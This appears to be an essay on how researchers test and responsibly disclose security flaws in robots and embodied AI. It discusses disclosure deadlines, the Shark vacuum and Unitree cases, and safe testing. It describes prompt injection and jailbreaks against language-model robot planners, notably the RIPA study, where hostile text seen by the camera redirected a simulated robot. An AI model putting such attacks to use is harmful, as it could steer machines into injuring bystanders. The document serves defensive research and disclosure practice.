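# Responsible publication of failures found in robots and embodied AI

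## Robot failures, dual use and how software flaws are disclosed

Security researchers attack robots to learn how the machines fail. The results of a successful attack can help manufacturers, owners and other researchers, but they may also help somebody who wants to hurt people or spy on them. Responsible publication concerns what the researcher should then release, to whom, and when. Computer security has developed working conventions for this over decades of debate, but robotics has not. In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, Righetti and Boulanin (2026) found no regulation specific to their field and little guidance on how to share work that others could misuse.

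The robots at issue are embodied AI, meaning AI systems that sense and act in the physical world through a body such as an arm, a vehicle, a drone or a humanoid. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) place these systems where classical robots and AI agents overlap. They have a body, unlike a chatbot, and more autonomy than a factory arm. Perlo and colleagues concede that the term "embodied AI" is partly a marketing device. Such machines already deliver packages, patrol public places as guards and help care for the elderly, so their failures can affect people who did not buy them.

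### The layers of a robot

*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot built around a large AI model into seven components, from perception to the motors and remote servers. Five layers are enough for questions of disclosure, starting with the one an owner usually encounters first.

A robot's cloud account connects it to the manufacturer's servers, which may store maps and camera footage, send out updates and run the larger AI models. The typical failure here is a missing permission check. A server that sends a robot's video to any logged-in customer, rather than only to the robot's owner, can expose every unit of the product at once.

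During wireless setup, the owner's phone sends a new robot the local network's password, often over a short-range radio link such as Bluetooth. If the robot accepts instructions from any phone in range, or if every unit ships with the same secret, a passer-by can configure it as the owner did.

A robot's underlying software consists of an ordinary operating system and middleware, which carries messages between the cameras, the planning program and the motors. Many robots use the open-source middleware ROS or its successor, ROS 2. Failures in this software resemble those of any computer network. A component may act on a message without checking who sent it, or a software package may contain hostile code before the manufacturer installs it. Righetti and Boulanin report that most ROS users admit they invest too little in security.

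Recent robots differ from earlier ones in the layer that decides what to do. In some, a large language model, often one that also takes images, serves as a planner. It splits "tidy the table" into steps, and other software carries out each step. In others, a vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements, often with no separate plan to inspect. Either design can fail through a jailbreak, an input that makes a model carry out a request its safety training should make it refuse. Gong and colleagues cite demonstrations on two commercial robots, Clearpath's wheeled Jackal and Unitree's four-legged Go2. Both designs can also fail when the user is not hostile. The model may treat text on a sign in the room as an order, an altered image may mislead it, or someone with access to the training data may have planted a hidden trigger.

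Motor control, the lowest layer, converts a chosen action into movements the hardware can manage, and then into commands for the motors. An attacker who reaches this layer directly can freeze the robot or change its path. The robot can also injure someone when motor control works as designed, if a higher layer sends it a harmful command.

In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) distinguish where an attack enters from where its effect appears. An attack that uses a hostile sign, for example, enters through the physical environment, passes through planning and ends in movement. They count motor control as the entry point only when the attacker directly manipulates trajectories, motor commands or the halting logic. This distinction matters for disclosure because the company that can repair the entry point may not be the one whose robot arm did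 the damage.

The survey by Liu and colleagues covers 58 attack records up to 15 August 2026. Researchers have studied perception and the interface through which a model issues actions far more than middleware, networking, long-term memory and communication between robots. Liu and colleagues warn that such counts measure research attention, not the probability of attack. The scarcity of research on network flaws is therefore not evidence that they are rare.

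### Flaws with a patch and flaws without one

An implementation flaw is an error in code, configuration or hardware that a specific change can fix. Suppose a robot's setup link accepts any phone because a programmer left out the ownership check. Once the manufacturer adds the check and owners install the update, attackers can no longer exploit the flaw.

A model-level flaw comes from how a model was trained or is used, and no single patch can fix it. Suppose a robot's planner refuses a plain request to push someone over but complies when the same request is part of a story. The planner learned to refuse from training examples that did not cover every way of asking, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. The developer can train the model further, filter its inputs or add an independent check on its actions. Each of these may lower the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts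 that meet a study's definition of success, but the developer cannot claim that any of them has eliminated the flaw.

Some AI companies already take reports of security vulnerabilities and jailbreaks through separate channels. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, excludes adversarial testing of its models from its vulnerability channel and asks people to send jailbreaks to a different address.

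Most of the dispute over publication comes from this difference. Asking a researcher to stay silent until a fix arrives makes sense if one is coming. With a model-level flaw, it is much less clear what would count as a fix or how anyone would know it had arrived. Real attacks also combine the two kinds of flaw. If an attacker gets in through an unsecured setup link and then uses prompts to make the planner order a dangerous movement, the manufacturer can fix only the first flaw with an ordinary update.

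### Dual use, and why a failure is not a capability

According to Righetti and Boulanin, the US Office of Technology Assessment coined "dual use" in the 1990s for technologies that underlie weapons of mass destruction but also have peaceful uses. Specialists in arms control and export control still use the term narrowly, for technology with both civilian and military uses. The broad sense covers anything made for a good or harmless purpose that somebody could also use to cause harm, whether or not a military is involved. The broad sense fits robot security, where the attacker may be a stalker or a burglar. A dual-use finding is therefore a research result that can be used for both defence and deliberate harm.

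Much of the worry about openness in robotics concerns new capabilities. Righetti and Boulanin give the example of Betaflight, a free flight-control program for small drones that Ukrainian drone makers now use in attack drones. Publishing a capability helps readers build or improve their own machines, while publishing a failure gives them some power over someone else's. The people at risk are those who own that machine or stand near it, and there is usually an identifiable manufacturer who could address the failure. The reader's power over the machine also ends if a repair reaches every unit, whereas flight-control software keeps working after its release.

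Righetti and Boulanin attribute weaknesses in open robot software to poor security practice "rather than a dual-use problem". That seems right about the weaknesses themselves, which have no good use. But a description of them may be dual-use, because an intruder may be able to exploit them using the same details an engineer needs to repair them.

### Pattern and operational detail

How far a description helps the intruder depends on what it contains. The pattern is the class of failure, why it exists and what it implies for defence. Operational detail is what a reader needs to reproduce the attack on a given machine, such as exact inputs, code, settings and sequence. An invented finding about an invented hospital delivery robot, the Porter, shows the difference. Written as a pattern, it might run:

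> The Porter accepts setup commands by short-range radio from any nearby phone, because it doesn't check that the phone belongs to the hospital. A visitor in the corridor could take over the steering. Hospitals should switch off the setup radio after installation. Makers of similar robots should protect setup with a secret unique to each robot.

With operational detail, the same finding might run:

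> On a Porter with firmware 4.2, connect to the setup service, send the first message printed below, wait for the reply, and send the second. The attached program does this automatically and opens a steering console.

A real report of the second sort would also print the messages and attach the program. Such a program is called a proof of concept, which means code or a demonstration showing that a flaw can be exploited. The hospital's technician can act on the first version and gains little from the second, but an engineer who has to confirm that a repair works would much rather have the second. An attacker with skill, time and a Porter to experiment on might work out the second from the first without help. The case for withholding depends partly on how often that happens.

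A model-level flaw is harder to describe without revealing the operational detail, which may be only a few sentences of ordinary language. A careful description of the class of flaw can come close to supplying those sentences.

Software security has long practised partial publication. When the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US government-funded body that passes vulnerability reports between researchers and manufacturers, announced its disclosure rules in 2000, Government Technology reported that the center would keep withholding code that exploits a flaw. In July 2025, Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, began publishing notices that reveal even less. Within about a week of each private report, it names the manufacturer, the product and the relevant dates. Willis (2025) described the notice as "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". It reveals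 that a problem exists but omits the operational detail and the pattern.

### How software flaws reach the public

Coordinated disclosure means telling the manufacturer privately and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. Many researchers dislike its older name, "responsible disclosure", because it implies that the alternative, full publication, is irresponsible. Full publication means releasing a finding with its operational detail whether or not a fix exists. Google (2010) set out the case for each and noted that the field had not agreed on which keeps users safer.

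The coordinated process begins when the researcher reports the flaw privately to the manufacturer or, if nobody answers or several companies share the flaw, to a coordinator. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff try to verify the report, decide whether to take it on, and contact the manufacturer. They turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or staff time is short.

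During the embargo, the period between the private report and publication, the manufacturer reproduces the problem, then writes, tests and distributes a fix. Secrecy is only partial during this time. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC generally informs anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, which may include makers of unaffected products, outside experts, sponsors and operators of critical infrastructure it believes to be at risk.

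At some point the flaw receives a CVE identifier, a public number that everyone can use to refer to it. Certain organisations, many of them manufacturers, have authority to issue these numbers. CERT/CC prefers that manufacturers with this authority number the flaws in their own products, and assigns the number itself if the manufacturer declines or if no affected company has the authority. The manufacturer or coordinator then publishes an advisory, and the researcher often publishes a technical account. The CVE record is also published and feeds into the US National Vulnerability Database.

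Since 9 October 2000, CERT/CC has disclosed flaws 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists (CERT/CC, 2000). The centre considers 45 days already hard for a large organisation to meet. It also argues that researchers who see no prospect of orderly publication tend to publish on their own to pressure the manufacturer into acting. The period is shorter if the flaw is being actively exploited, and longer if fixing it requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system.

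Project Zero long gave manufacturers 90 days to patch a flaw before making it public. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Outbound Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a model text for others to adopt, sets 90 days as the maximum. From 2021, Project Zero allowed another 30 days after a patch was released for users to install it. Under its *90+30 policy*, a flaw that the manufacturer patched on day 47 became public on day 77.

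That rule ended on 13 November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero will now publish 90 days after the report, regardless of whether or when a fix appears. The limit drops to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. She argues that AI systems have made attackers more likely to find the same flaw during the embargo and let them work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so the extra 30 days gave users a false sense of secrecy. The team itself now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Silvanovich phased in the cuts because manufacturers warned that an abrupt change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and that companies unable to meet the new deadline might stop trying.

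Project Zero's public list gives some idea of how embargoes work in practice. On 3 November 2026, more than forty reports were still within their 90-day deadline. Microsoft had fixed one Windows flaw in 8 days, and Imagination had taken 101 days to fix one in a graphics driver. Six other reports had passed the deadline without a fix, and five of those concerned Google's own Android software and Pixel phones. For most of the repaired flaws, the list doesn't show when the fix first reached a user's device.

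Three days after Silvanovich's announcement, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest. The new limits apply to flaws that Anthropic reports to others from 1 January 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. The company will withhold full technical details for 30 days after a patch is available and keeps a 7-day limit for flaws that attackers are already using.

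The conventions conflict. Anthropic sets its deadline by severity, whereas Silvanovich argues that severity has no bearing on how soon an attacker will find a flaw. Much like the other two, OpenAI expected its models to find more and harder bugs, but in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) it left its timelines open-ended by default, rather than shortening them, to give maintainers time for repairs. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins also criticised the shorter deadlines in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, predicting that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up".

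Disclosure policies allow some flexibility for products that are hard to update. Project Zero has made rare exceptions, including for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor design, and Anthropic will negotiate over software in critical infrastructure. Whether robots should be treated like ordinary software or like these exceptions depends on how quickly anyone can repair them.

All of these time limits are conventions, not law. Laws may impose duties on manufacturers, but organisations set the 45- and 90-day limits for themselves and can change them at any time. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* puts the normal range at 45 to 90 days and advises both sides to treat any period as the start of a negotiation.

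### Four views of what a researcher owes

There is no settled convention for disclosing failures in robots. Supporters of coordinated disclosure would follow the software practice of telling the manufacturer privately, then publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. Supporters of full publication would publish the finding with its operational detail whether or not a fix exists, so that owners can protect themselves and manufacturers are under pressure to act. Others would publish the pattern so that defenders everywhere can learn from it, but withhold the operational detail. Some would have reviewers from the field decide instead of the individual author, as biology does with some of its riskier research.

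## Testing attacks on robots without hurting anyone

Researchers have duties before they have anything to publish, and supporters of all four views can accept these duties. Attacking a robot means trying to make it move in a way its manufacturer didn't intend. If the attack works, the robot may hit someone nearby.

### Rules for a physical test

Researchers should attack only machines that they own or have the owner's permission to test, and should keep those machines off any network that connects to other people's machines. Isolation matters most when an attack can spread. Olivier Laflamme used only two robots in one room to show that a hacked Unitree G1 humanoid could pass the attack to another, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

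Researchers should use simulation first wherever it is adequate for the question. They can test whether a planner will accept a forbidden order without moving a robot arm, but they will eventually need a real arm to find out whether it would swing hard enough to break a wrist.

During a physical trial, everyone, including the research team, should stay out of reach of the worst movement the robot could make, which may be much larger than the one the attack is meant to cause. The safe distance depends on the robot's reach, its top speed and how far it travels while stopping. A robot arm needs a fence around it, and a drone needs to fly inside a net.

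Somebody must also be able to stop the robot without relying on the software under attack. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes flaws in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. One flaw let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi send it commands, including the emergency stop. Another let an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and stop the operator from regaining control. A switch wired directly into the motors' power supply doesn't depend on that software, but cutting the power makes a humanoid fall over and a drone drop. The team should therefore test the stop before the attack, and hang a legged robot from a frame.

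Tests should use harmless stand-ins for knives, chemicals and people. Blindfold, a study of attacks on robots controlled by language models, used them in place of dangerous objects. The stand-ins have to look real in the robot's camera images, because a model that recognises a toy knife as a toy may accept an order that it would refuse with a real one.

Finally, the team should run no more physical trials than it needs to answer its question. One success is enough to show that an attack can work. Measuring how often it works takes many trials, which is a good reason to do that in simulation.

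### RIPA and the limits of simulation

In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) ran every trial in simulation. The robot was a virtual TurtleBot3, a small wheeled machine common in teaching and research, with a language model choosing its actions. It received an order to drive to one zone, and an attack succeeded if the robot headed for a different zone. The hostile instructions represented text that the robot's camera might read on an object. Dorzhiev tried three kinds of text 100 times each on each of five language models. Of the 1,500 attacks, 83.5% succeeded. The larger of two Llama models followed all three kinds every time, while the smaller one never followed the bluntest kind and always followed the other two.

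Smaller sets of trials used synthetic speech and false distance readings. The false readings showed nonexistent obstacles around the robot, and in all 90 trials the model turned or stopped as the attacker wanted.

In five runs, one attack on one model succeeded every time, but in 100 runs it succeeded only 61 times. An attack with a true success rate of 61% will succeed every time in about one in every twelve sets of five runs, so five runs can easily mislead. The 61% figure also needs care, because Dorzhiev counted a run as a failed attack if the model's server took too long to answer, which happened in about 15 of the 100 runs. Among runs that produced an answer, the attack succeeded about 72% of the time.

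Dorzhiev recommends at least 100 runs as a baseline. That many runs are easy to do in simulation, but each run on a real robot risks an accident. A reasonable compromise is to measure how often the movement happens in simulation, then use a handful of physical trials to check that it happens at all on a real robot.

RIPA provides good evidence that a language model can choose the wrong destination when hostile text reaches it, but little evidence about injury. The test images were computer-generated files, and the false distance readings went into the robot's messaging software without passing through a real or simulated sensor. Dorzhiev acknowledges that an attacker with that much access could have steered the robot directly. An injury would also require the robot to move with enough force, its lower-level limits to allow the movement, and a person to be in the way and fail to step aside,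 none of which the experiment tested.

Simulation can give misleading results even for software. Dorzhiev built a filter to catch hostile text and first tested a simplified version, which let through 52.6% of disguised attacks. The version used in the robot program let through 10.2%. Physical details missing from a simulation could make an attack seem more or less dangerous than it is. For example, poor lighting might make a hostile sign unreadable, while a slippery floor might make a real robot slide past the point where the simulated one stopped.

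Dorzhiev released all the code, data and results. In the paper's ethics statement, Dorzhiev writes that the work has a defensive purpose and involved no physical robot, and asks readers to use the material to build defences. Dorzhiev also points out that turning on authentication in ROS 2 would block the false distance readings.

The statement mentions no outside review and no notice to the companies behind the five models or to the maintainers of ROS 2. Dorzhiev justifies releasing the code as useful for defensive research and reproducibility, but doesn't discuss whether describing the attacks would have been enough. The remedy, authentication between software components, covers only one of the three routes and does nothing about a hostile sign or a spoken command. The larger gap is that simulation protected people only during the tests, and a reader can use the published code on a real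 robot. The danger is probably small, because the attacks belong to a well-known class and only send a robot to the wrong place, but Dorzhiev should have made that argument in the statement.

### The DEF CON 34 contest

A contest lets many people attack robots in a setting the organiser controls. At DEF CON 34, the August 2026 edition of a large hacker conference, the security company VicOne ran a "Physical AI Safety Stress Test" in which teams scored by solving set challenges. The challenges covered AI models, perception, cloud services, communication between robot components, and the small computers built into the hardware. VicOne (2026) reported that 16 teams produced 25 successful solutions. Teams solved nearly every core challenge at least once, and the only challenge no team solved was an advanced one involving cryptography and firmware flaws.

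The conference activities also included two physical robots, Reachy Mini and LeKiwi (The Robot Report, *VicOne releases free NVIDIA Isaac Sim cybersecurity extension*, 2026). Reachy Mini sits on a desk and LeKiwi is a small wheeled platform with an arm, so neither could do much damage in a crowded hall. Choosing a weak robot is a safety measure, provided that the researcher doesn't use the results to draw conclusions about strong ones.

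VicOne concluded that attacks can start in many layers of a robot and change its behaviour. The contest only partly supports this. Organisers usually write challenges to be solvable, so the number of solutions is weak evidence of how well commercial robots would resist attack. VicOne also sells robot security testing. The day it reported the results, it released a free tool that runs attack scenarios, some of them from the contest, on a simulated copy of a developer's own robot, often called a digital twin. A manufacturer can therefore learn from an attack without anybody repeating it on a physical robot.

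### The Shark vacuum case

RIPA and the contest both kept strangers' machines out of their experiments. A researcher who publishes as tokay0 found this harder when he examined SharkNinja robot vacuums.

Each Shark vacuum holds a digital certificate that identifies it to the Amazon servers SharkNinja uses. On some vacuums, the certificate's permissions covered every Shark device in the same server region instead of just that vacuum. Someone who extracted such a certificate from their own vacuum could run commands on other people's. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026), the intruder could watch through the camera, drive the robot, and read the Wi-Fi password and the map of the house. SharkNinja could fix this implementation flaw by correcting the permissions on the server.

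tokay0 took control only of vacuums he had bought. He used the certificate from one to command a second, a different model that he had purchased purely as a target, and watched its live video while it drove around. These tests established that the flaw was real and that it crossed from one model to another.

He then used the certificate to watch one server region for 24 hours. He counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers, and 673,816 of those devices (44%) sent a reply that he took to confirm they would run remote commands. He believed the true number of vulnerable devices was higher, but Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* quotes him calling the exact figure "difficult to estimate".

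By his account, he contacted SharkNinja on 1 March 2026 and sent the details on 11 March. The company acknowledged them the next day and told him on 27 April that it was reviewing the report. On 11 June he applied for a CVE identifier and got no answer. SharkNinja wrote on 3 July that it would give him a completion date by 10 July, but he heard nothing more. He published on 13 July, describing the method but withholding his scripts because the flaw was still unfixed. He also said the company had played down the flaw's severity and questioned whether it deserved a CVE.

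According to Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, the flaw was fixed on 20 July, a week after publication and 131 days after SharkNinja received the details. Owners didn't have to install anything. On 21 July, Tom's Hardware updated *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* with a statement in which SharkNinja said it had "completely addressed the identified vulnerability" and took privacy seriously, but did not explain why the repair took more than four months. Vacuum Wars found no public evidence that anybody had used the flaw against customers.

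### Whether the 24-hour watch was justified

The best argument for the watch is that the number of affected devices bears on how urgently a company should act. SharkNinja had reportedly doubted the severity, and a count of over 600,000 devices is harder to dismiss than two hacked vacuums on a researcher's floor. tokay0 also appears to have collected serial numbers and replies, and there is no sign that he looked at video from anybody's home.

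But the owners of 1.5 million vacuums had not agreed to take part, and he could read their devices' traffic only because of the flaw he was reporting. SharkNinja's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, in a version from before the case, lets researchers use an exploit only as far as necessary to confirm that a flaw exists, then requires them to stop and report it. SharkNinja promises not to pursue legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to comply. He had already confirmed the flaw on the two purchased vacuums, so monitoring the other vacuums' traffic seems to fall outside that promise. The company has an obvious interest in this rule, since it keeps researchers from learning how large a problem is, but the rule also protects customers from strangers who might look through their data.

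Published accounts differ on whether he only listened or also sent a command. The Hacker News says the 673,816 devices "emitted" a response, while Tom's Hardware and Rogerson say they answered a "command probe". Recording messages already passing through the server would be a limited invasion of privacy, but sending the probe would mean experimenting on hundreds of thousands of robots in strangers' homes without knowing what they were doing. Even a harmless command can have unexpected effects on old firmware, and counting the devices would not justify that risk.

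If tokay0 only listened, a short watch was defensible, but a full day was probably too long. A few minutes would have shown that the certificate exposed far more than one household, and SharkNinja could have counted its own devices. tokay0 could also have demonstrated the flaw on a volunteer's vacuum. Something similar happened in February 2026, when Sammy Azdoufal found that DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 robot vacuums in 24 countries (Fortune, 2026). According to the privacy association IAPP, he was in contact with a journalist and viewed the journalist's living room through the journalist's own vacuum. That gave the journalist direct evidence, although Azdoufal had also received data from thousands of strangers' devices. Tom's Hardware reported that DJI repaired the flaw within weeks and that Azdoufal later collected a $30,000 bounty.

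### Why ethics boards rarely examine these tests

University boards review research on people before it starts, but most attacks on machines fall outside their authority. In the United States, a federal regulation called the Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information, either by interacting with that person or by using their identifiable private information. A robot doesn't meet that definition, and neither does a passer-by it might hit, since the researcher isn't studying the passer-by. Using video from a stranger's home would probably count as research on a human subject, but boards could reasonably disagree about a list of serial numbers without names. Independent researchers like tokay0 usually have no board to ask.

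The gap has caused trouble in software. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes to Linux's volunteer maintainers to see whether they would notice. The university's board decided that this was not research on humans. The maintainers, who had spent time on the experiment without agreeing to it, disagreed strongly, and the researchers withdrew their paper in 2021.

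The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapts the principles behind American medical research ethics to computing. It directs researchers to consider everyone their work might affect, not only its subjects. Respect for persons requires consent where possible and protection for people who cannot give it. Beneficence means weighing likely harms against likely benefits and reducing the harms. Justice concerns who bears the risks and who benefits. The fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, includes being open about methods and accountable for results. tokay0 could not have asked 1.5 million owners for consent, so under these principles he had to collect as little data as possible and delete what he no longer needed.

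Leading security conferences have adopted similar expectations. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy asks authors whose experiments may put people at risk to report any ethics-board decision and explain how they protected those affected. Authors who found vulnerabilities must also describe what they did about them, a question that RIPA's statement leaves largely open. Since 2025, the USENIX Security Symposium has required every submission to discuss ethics. But conferences review papers after the experiments are over, so rejecting a paper about a reckless test can't prevent an injury during that test.

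### What a review of a physical test would check

A useful review would take place before the robot is switched on and resemble a laboratory safety inspection more than a review of consent forms. Suppose a team wants to know whether an attacker could drive the Porter, the invented hospital robot described earlier, into a patient. The reviewer would first ask which part of the question needs a real Porter. The team can study the setup flaw with the wheels off the ground and calculate the force of a collision from the robot's weight and speed. It may then need only a few runs at a padded dummy in an empty hall.

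For those runs, the reviewer would check who owns the robot, what else its radio and cloud account can reach, and whether the barrier would hold if the robot hit it at top speed. The person running the attack should not also hold the stop switch, because they will be watching a screen and hoping the attack succeeds. The plan should set the number of runs and list the events that end the session early, such as any movement the team did not predict. It should also say what the robot's cameras and microphones will record and how the team will restore the machine afterwards, since a Porter that returns to a hospital ward with the attacker's program still installed is dangerous even if the test went perfectly.

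Few ethics boards have the engineering knowledge to judge a plan for testing attacks on robots. A robotics engineer from another laboratory could review the plan in an afternoon. Ideally, this reviewer would have no stake in the paper and the authority to reject the plan.

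## The case for coordinated disclosure: tell the manufacturer, wait, then publish

An owner who learns that a robot is insecure can often do little except disconnect it. In the Shark case, the fault was on SharkNinja's servers, where no owner could correct it. Supporters of coordinated disclosure argue that the manufacturer should hear about a flaw first, since only the manufacturer can fix it, and should get all the operational detail, which its engineers need to test a repair.

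A manufacturer also knows which of its other products contain the same code. NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) describes a flaw in wireless setup that affected at least four Unitree models, two four-legged and two humanoid, because they shared firmware. Working alone, a researcher who could afford only one of these robots would have struggled to show that the others had the same flaw.

The wait before publication should have a fixed end date. A repair costs the manufacturer money now, while an unpublicized flaw costs it nothing until somebody exploits it, so a company with no deadline has good reason to put the work off. A fixed publication date gives it a reason to act sooner. Owners then learn about the flaw when they can already install the repair or, if the company misses the date, at least find out what to switch off. Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like a Bad One* (2025)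 treats publication without a fix as the fallback when private contact fails, since it can warn people and point them to workarounds.

Reporting privately to the manufacturer first can also make the finding more accurate. In October 2025, Olivier Laflamme and a colleague known as Ruikai bought a four-legged Unitree Go2 and within two days found a way to run their own code on it. Laflamme (2026) recounts in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* that Unitree replied the day after they asked where to send a report, and wanted to know whether the attack worked on newer firmware. It didn't, but that same day they found another way to reach the same faulty code, and this one worked on the newer firmware. If they had published immediately, owners with the newer firmware might have thought they were safe.

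Somebody broke the embargo in that case on 6 November by passing the confidential report outside Unitree. A researcher at a Chinese security laboratory shared it on X, apparently without realising it was private, and removed the post after Laflamme and Ruikai complained. Unitree had reproduced both attacks by 18 November and opened an official disclosure programme the next day. It sent out an update on 24 February 2026, and Laflamme published within three days.

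Publishing before a fix may deserve some of the credit. Unitree opened its programme two months after researchers made public an attack called UniPwn. The flaws it exploits were still in the firmware of several Unitree robots at the time, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). Laflamme describes the company as trying to rebuild trust after that episode. A manufacturer that has already suffered one public exploit has more reason to respond when researchers report flaws privately.

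### The standards and the bodies that number robot flaws

Two international standards describe the manufacturer's side of the process. ISO/IEC 29147, last revised in 2018, covers how a company should receive reports, communicate with the people who send them, and publish advisories. ISO/IEC 30111, revised in 2019, covers the work inside the company, from confirming a report to developing and releasing a fix. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Neither is specific to robots, and neither sets a date after which a researcher may publish.

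Getting a CVE identifier for a robot flaw can take persistence. Laflamme first tried to reserve numbers for the Go2 flaws on 5 January 2026. He got two on 20 February, within hours of approaching the security company VulnCheck. Austin Hackers Anonymous, a hacker group that can also issue CVE numbers, edited the record of the flaw in Unitree's shared firmware.

VicOne's LAB R7 now assigns CVE numbers specifically for flaws in robots, in AI systems that control physical behaviour, and in the simulators developers use to build them. VicOne says in its disclosure policy that it follows ISO/IEC 29147, and it asks researchers to include a proof of concept with each report.

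The laboratory's scope includes perception and decision-making, so some model-level flaws may qualify. It excludes products clearly marked as end-of-life, which is a significant gap because a discontinued delivery robot can still hit someone. A researcher who finds a flaw in such a robot would have to persuade the manufacturer directly or try a more general coordinator, such as CERT/CC.

### UniBLEed

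The most informative test of coordination with a robot manufacturer so far is UniBLEed, Laflamme's name for his 2026 research on the Unitree G1 EDU. The robot is a version of Unitree's G1 humanoid, which costs about $20,000, weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg) and is often found in laboratories and universities. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), Laflamme found two independent ways to take full control of the computer that runs the robot's movement.

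One of the flaws, CVE-2026-76639, can be exploited from a network connected to the robot. The other, CVE-2026-76640, starts over Bluetooth. It combined errors in the robot's firmware with a missing permission check in Unitree's cloud service, which would release a robot's secret key to a customer who didn't own that robot. Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots, according to Хакер's Russian-language report *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026).

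The dates in the table come from Laflamme's own timeline, The Hacker News, and Modern Robotics & A.I. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes part of that timeline.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Laflamme discovers the flaw in Unitree's cloud service |
| 1 July to 6 August | Unitree adds the missing ownership check |
| 6 August | Unitree pays a $5,000 bounty |
| 27 August | Laflamme publishes his technical account |
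| 1 September | Unitree releases firmware 1.5.5.0, according to Laflamme |

Much of this went as supporters of coordination would hope. Paganini reports that Unitree validated the findings quickly enough that Laflamme considered the collaboration close to ideal. The cloud fix came about two months after the report and required nothing from owners. At publication, Laflamme said it blocked the exact attack he had demonstrated. An intruder would now need either an account linked to the target robot or a key collected before July, which the new check can't revoke.

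The repairs to the robot itself are less certain. CVE-2026-76639 does not depend on the cloud service, so the ownership check did not fix it. On 28 August, The Hacker News found no guidance from Unitree confirming a repaired firmware version. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*, the advisory for the Bluetooth flaw, lists firmware up to 1.5.2 as affected and names no fixed version. On 2 September, Хакер reported that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the problems, but that it was still unclear whether owners could get them.

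According to Modern Robotics & A.I., version 1.5.5.0 reportedly blocks the Bluetooth attack, but Laflamme has not tested it. There is no sign that anyone else outside Unitree has either. Owners should install it, but a university deciding whether to let its G1 walk among students should not yet treat the robot as repaired.

It is also unclear which robots need the repair. Paganini writes that the attack works on any G1 within Bluetooth range, while the advisory and The Hacker News limit it to the G1 EDU, which Unitree lists as a separate model. The narrower claim is safer because it matches what Laflamme tested, but owners of the ordinary G1 still don't know whether their robots are affected, and only Unitree could easily tell them.

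In a comparable case outside robotics, Patrick Forck and Jeremy McCarthy found that a stranger could apply a trailer's brakes over Bluetooth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Vulnerability could let hacker hijack electric trailer braking system remotely via Bluetooth*. They told the manufacturer, Elecbrakes, in May 2026, and by July it had released updates for both brake controllers it was selling. The researchers also worked on verifying the fix, which is sensible to ask of finders because they already have a working attack and can run it again on the updated machine. Coordination didn't protect everyone, because an older controller with the same flaws had no update when the story became public.

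### When to publish, and how much

Laflamme published a full technical account five days before the date he gives for the new firmware. If he knew that the update was close, waiting a little longer would have done readers little harm. But he had found the cloud flaw roughly three or four months earlier, so he was near or past the 90 days that software researchers have usually allowed. He had told the manufacturer, given it time and seen it make one important repair, so he behaved well by the ordinary conventions of coordinated disclosure.

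Those conventions mainly govern timing. Laflamme could have waited just as long and then published a page that described the missing ownership check, warned owners about the unpatched firmware and advised other manufacturers to look for the same mistake. Instead, he explained how each stage of the attack worked, which the procedure neither required nor discouraged.

Even the official records go beyond the pattern. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, published both on the day of Laflamme's account. *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) and *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) each name the faulty components and outline how an attacker would combine them, but neither contains a working program. A list of where to look still saves a good deal of time for someone who already knows how to attack embedded computers. An owner mostly needs to know which versions are affected and to have a repaired version to install,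 but the repaired version is missing.

Supporters of coordinated disclosure can reply that the procedure was never meant to decide what a paper contains, and that the amount of detail matters less once the flaw is repaired. This reply holds when the repair has reached the robots. In the UniBLEed case the firmware repair had not reached them, so the amount of detail still mattered on the day of publication.

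### What a bounty buys

A bug bounty is a manufacturer's payment to someone who privately reports a flaw. Accounts of Unitree's payment differ. The timeline Paganini quotes lists $5,000, with $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for the network attack. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives $6,700 without a breakdown. The extra $1,700 could be a later payment or a reward for other flaws, but this is a guess. $5,000 is the better-supported figure for the two published attacks.

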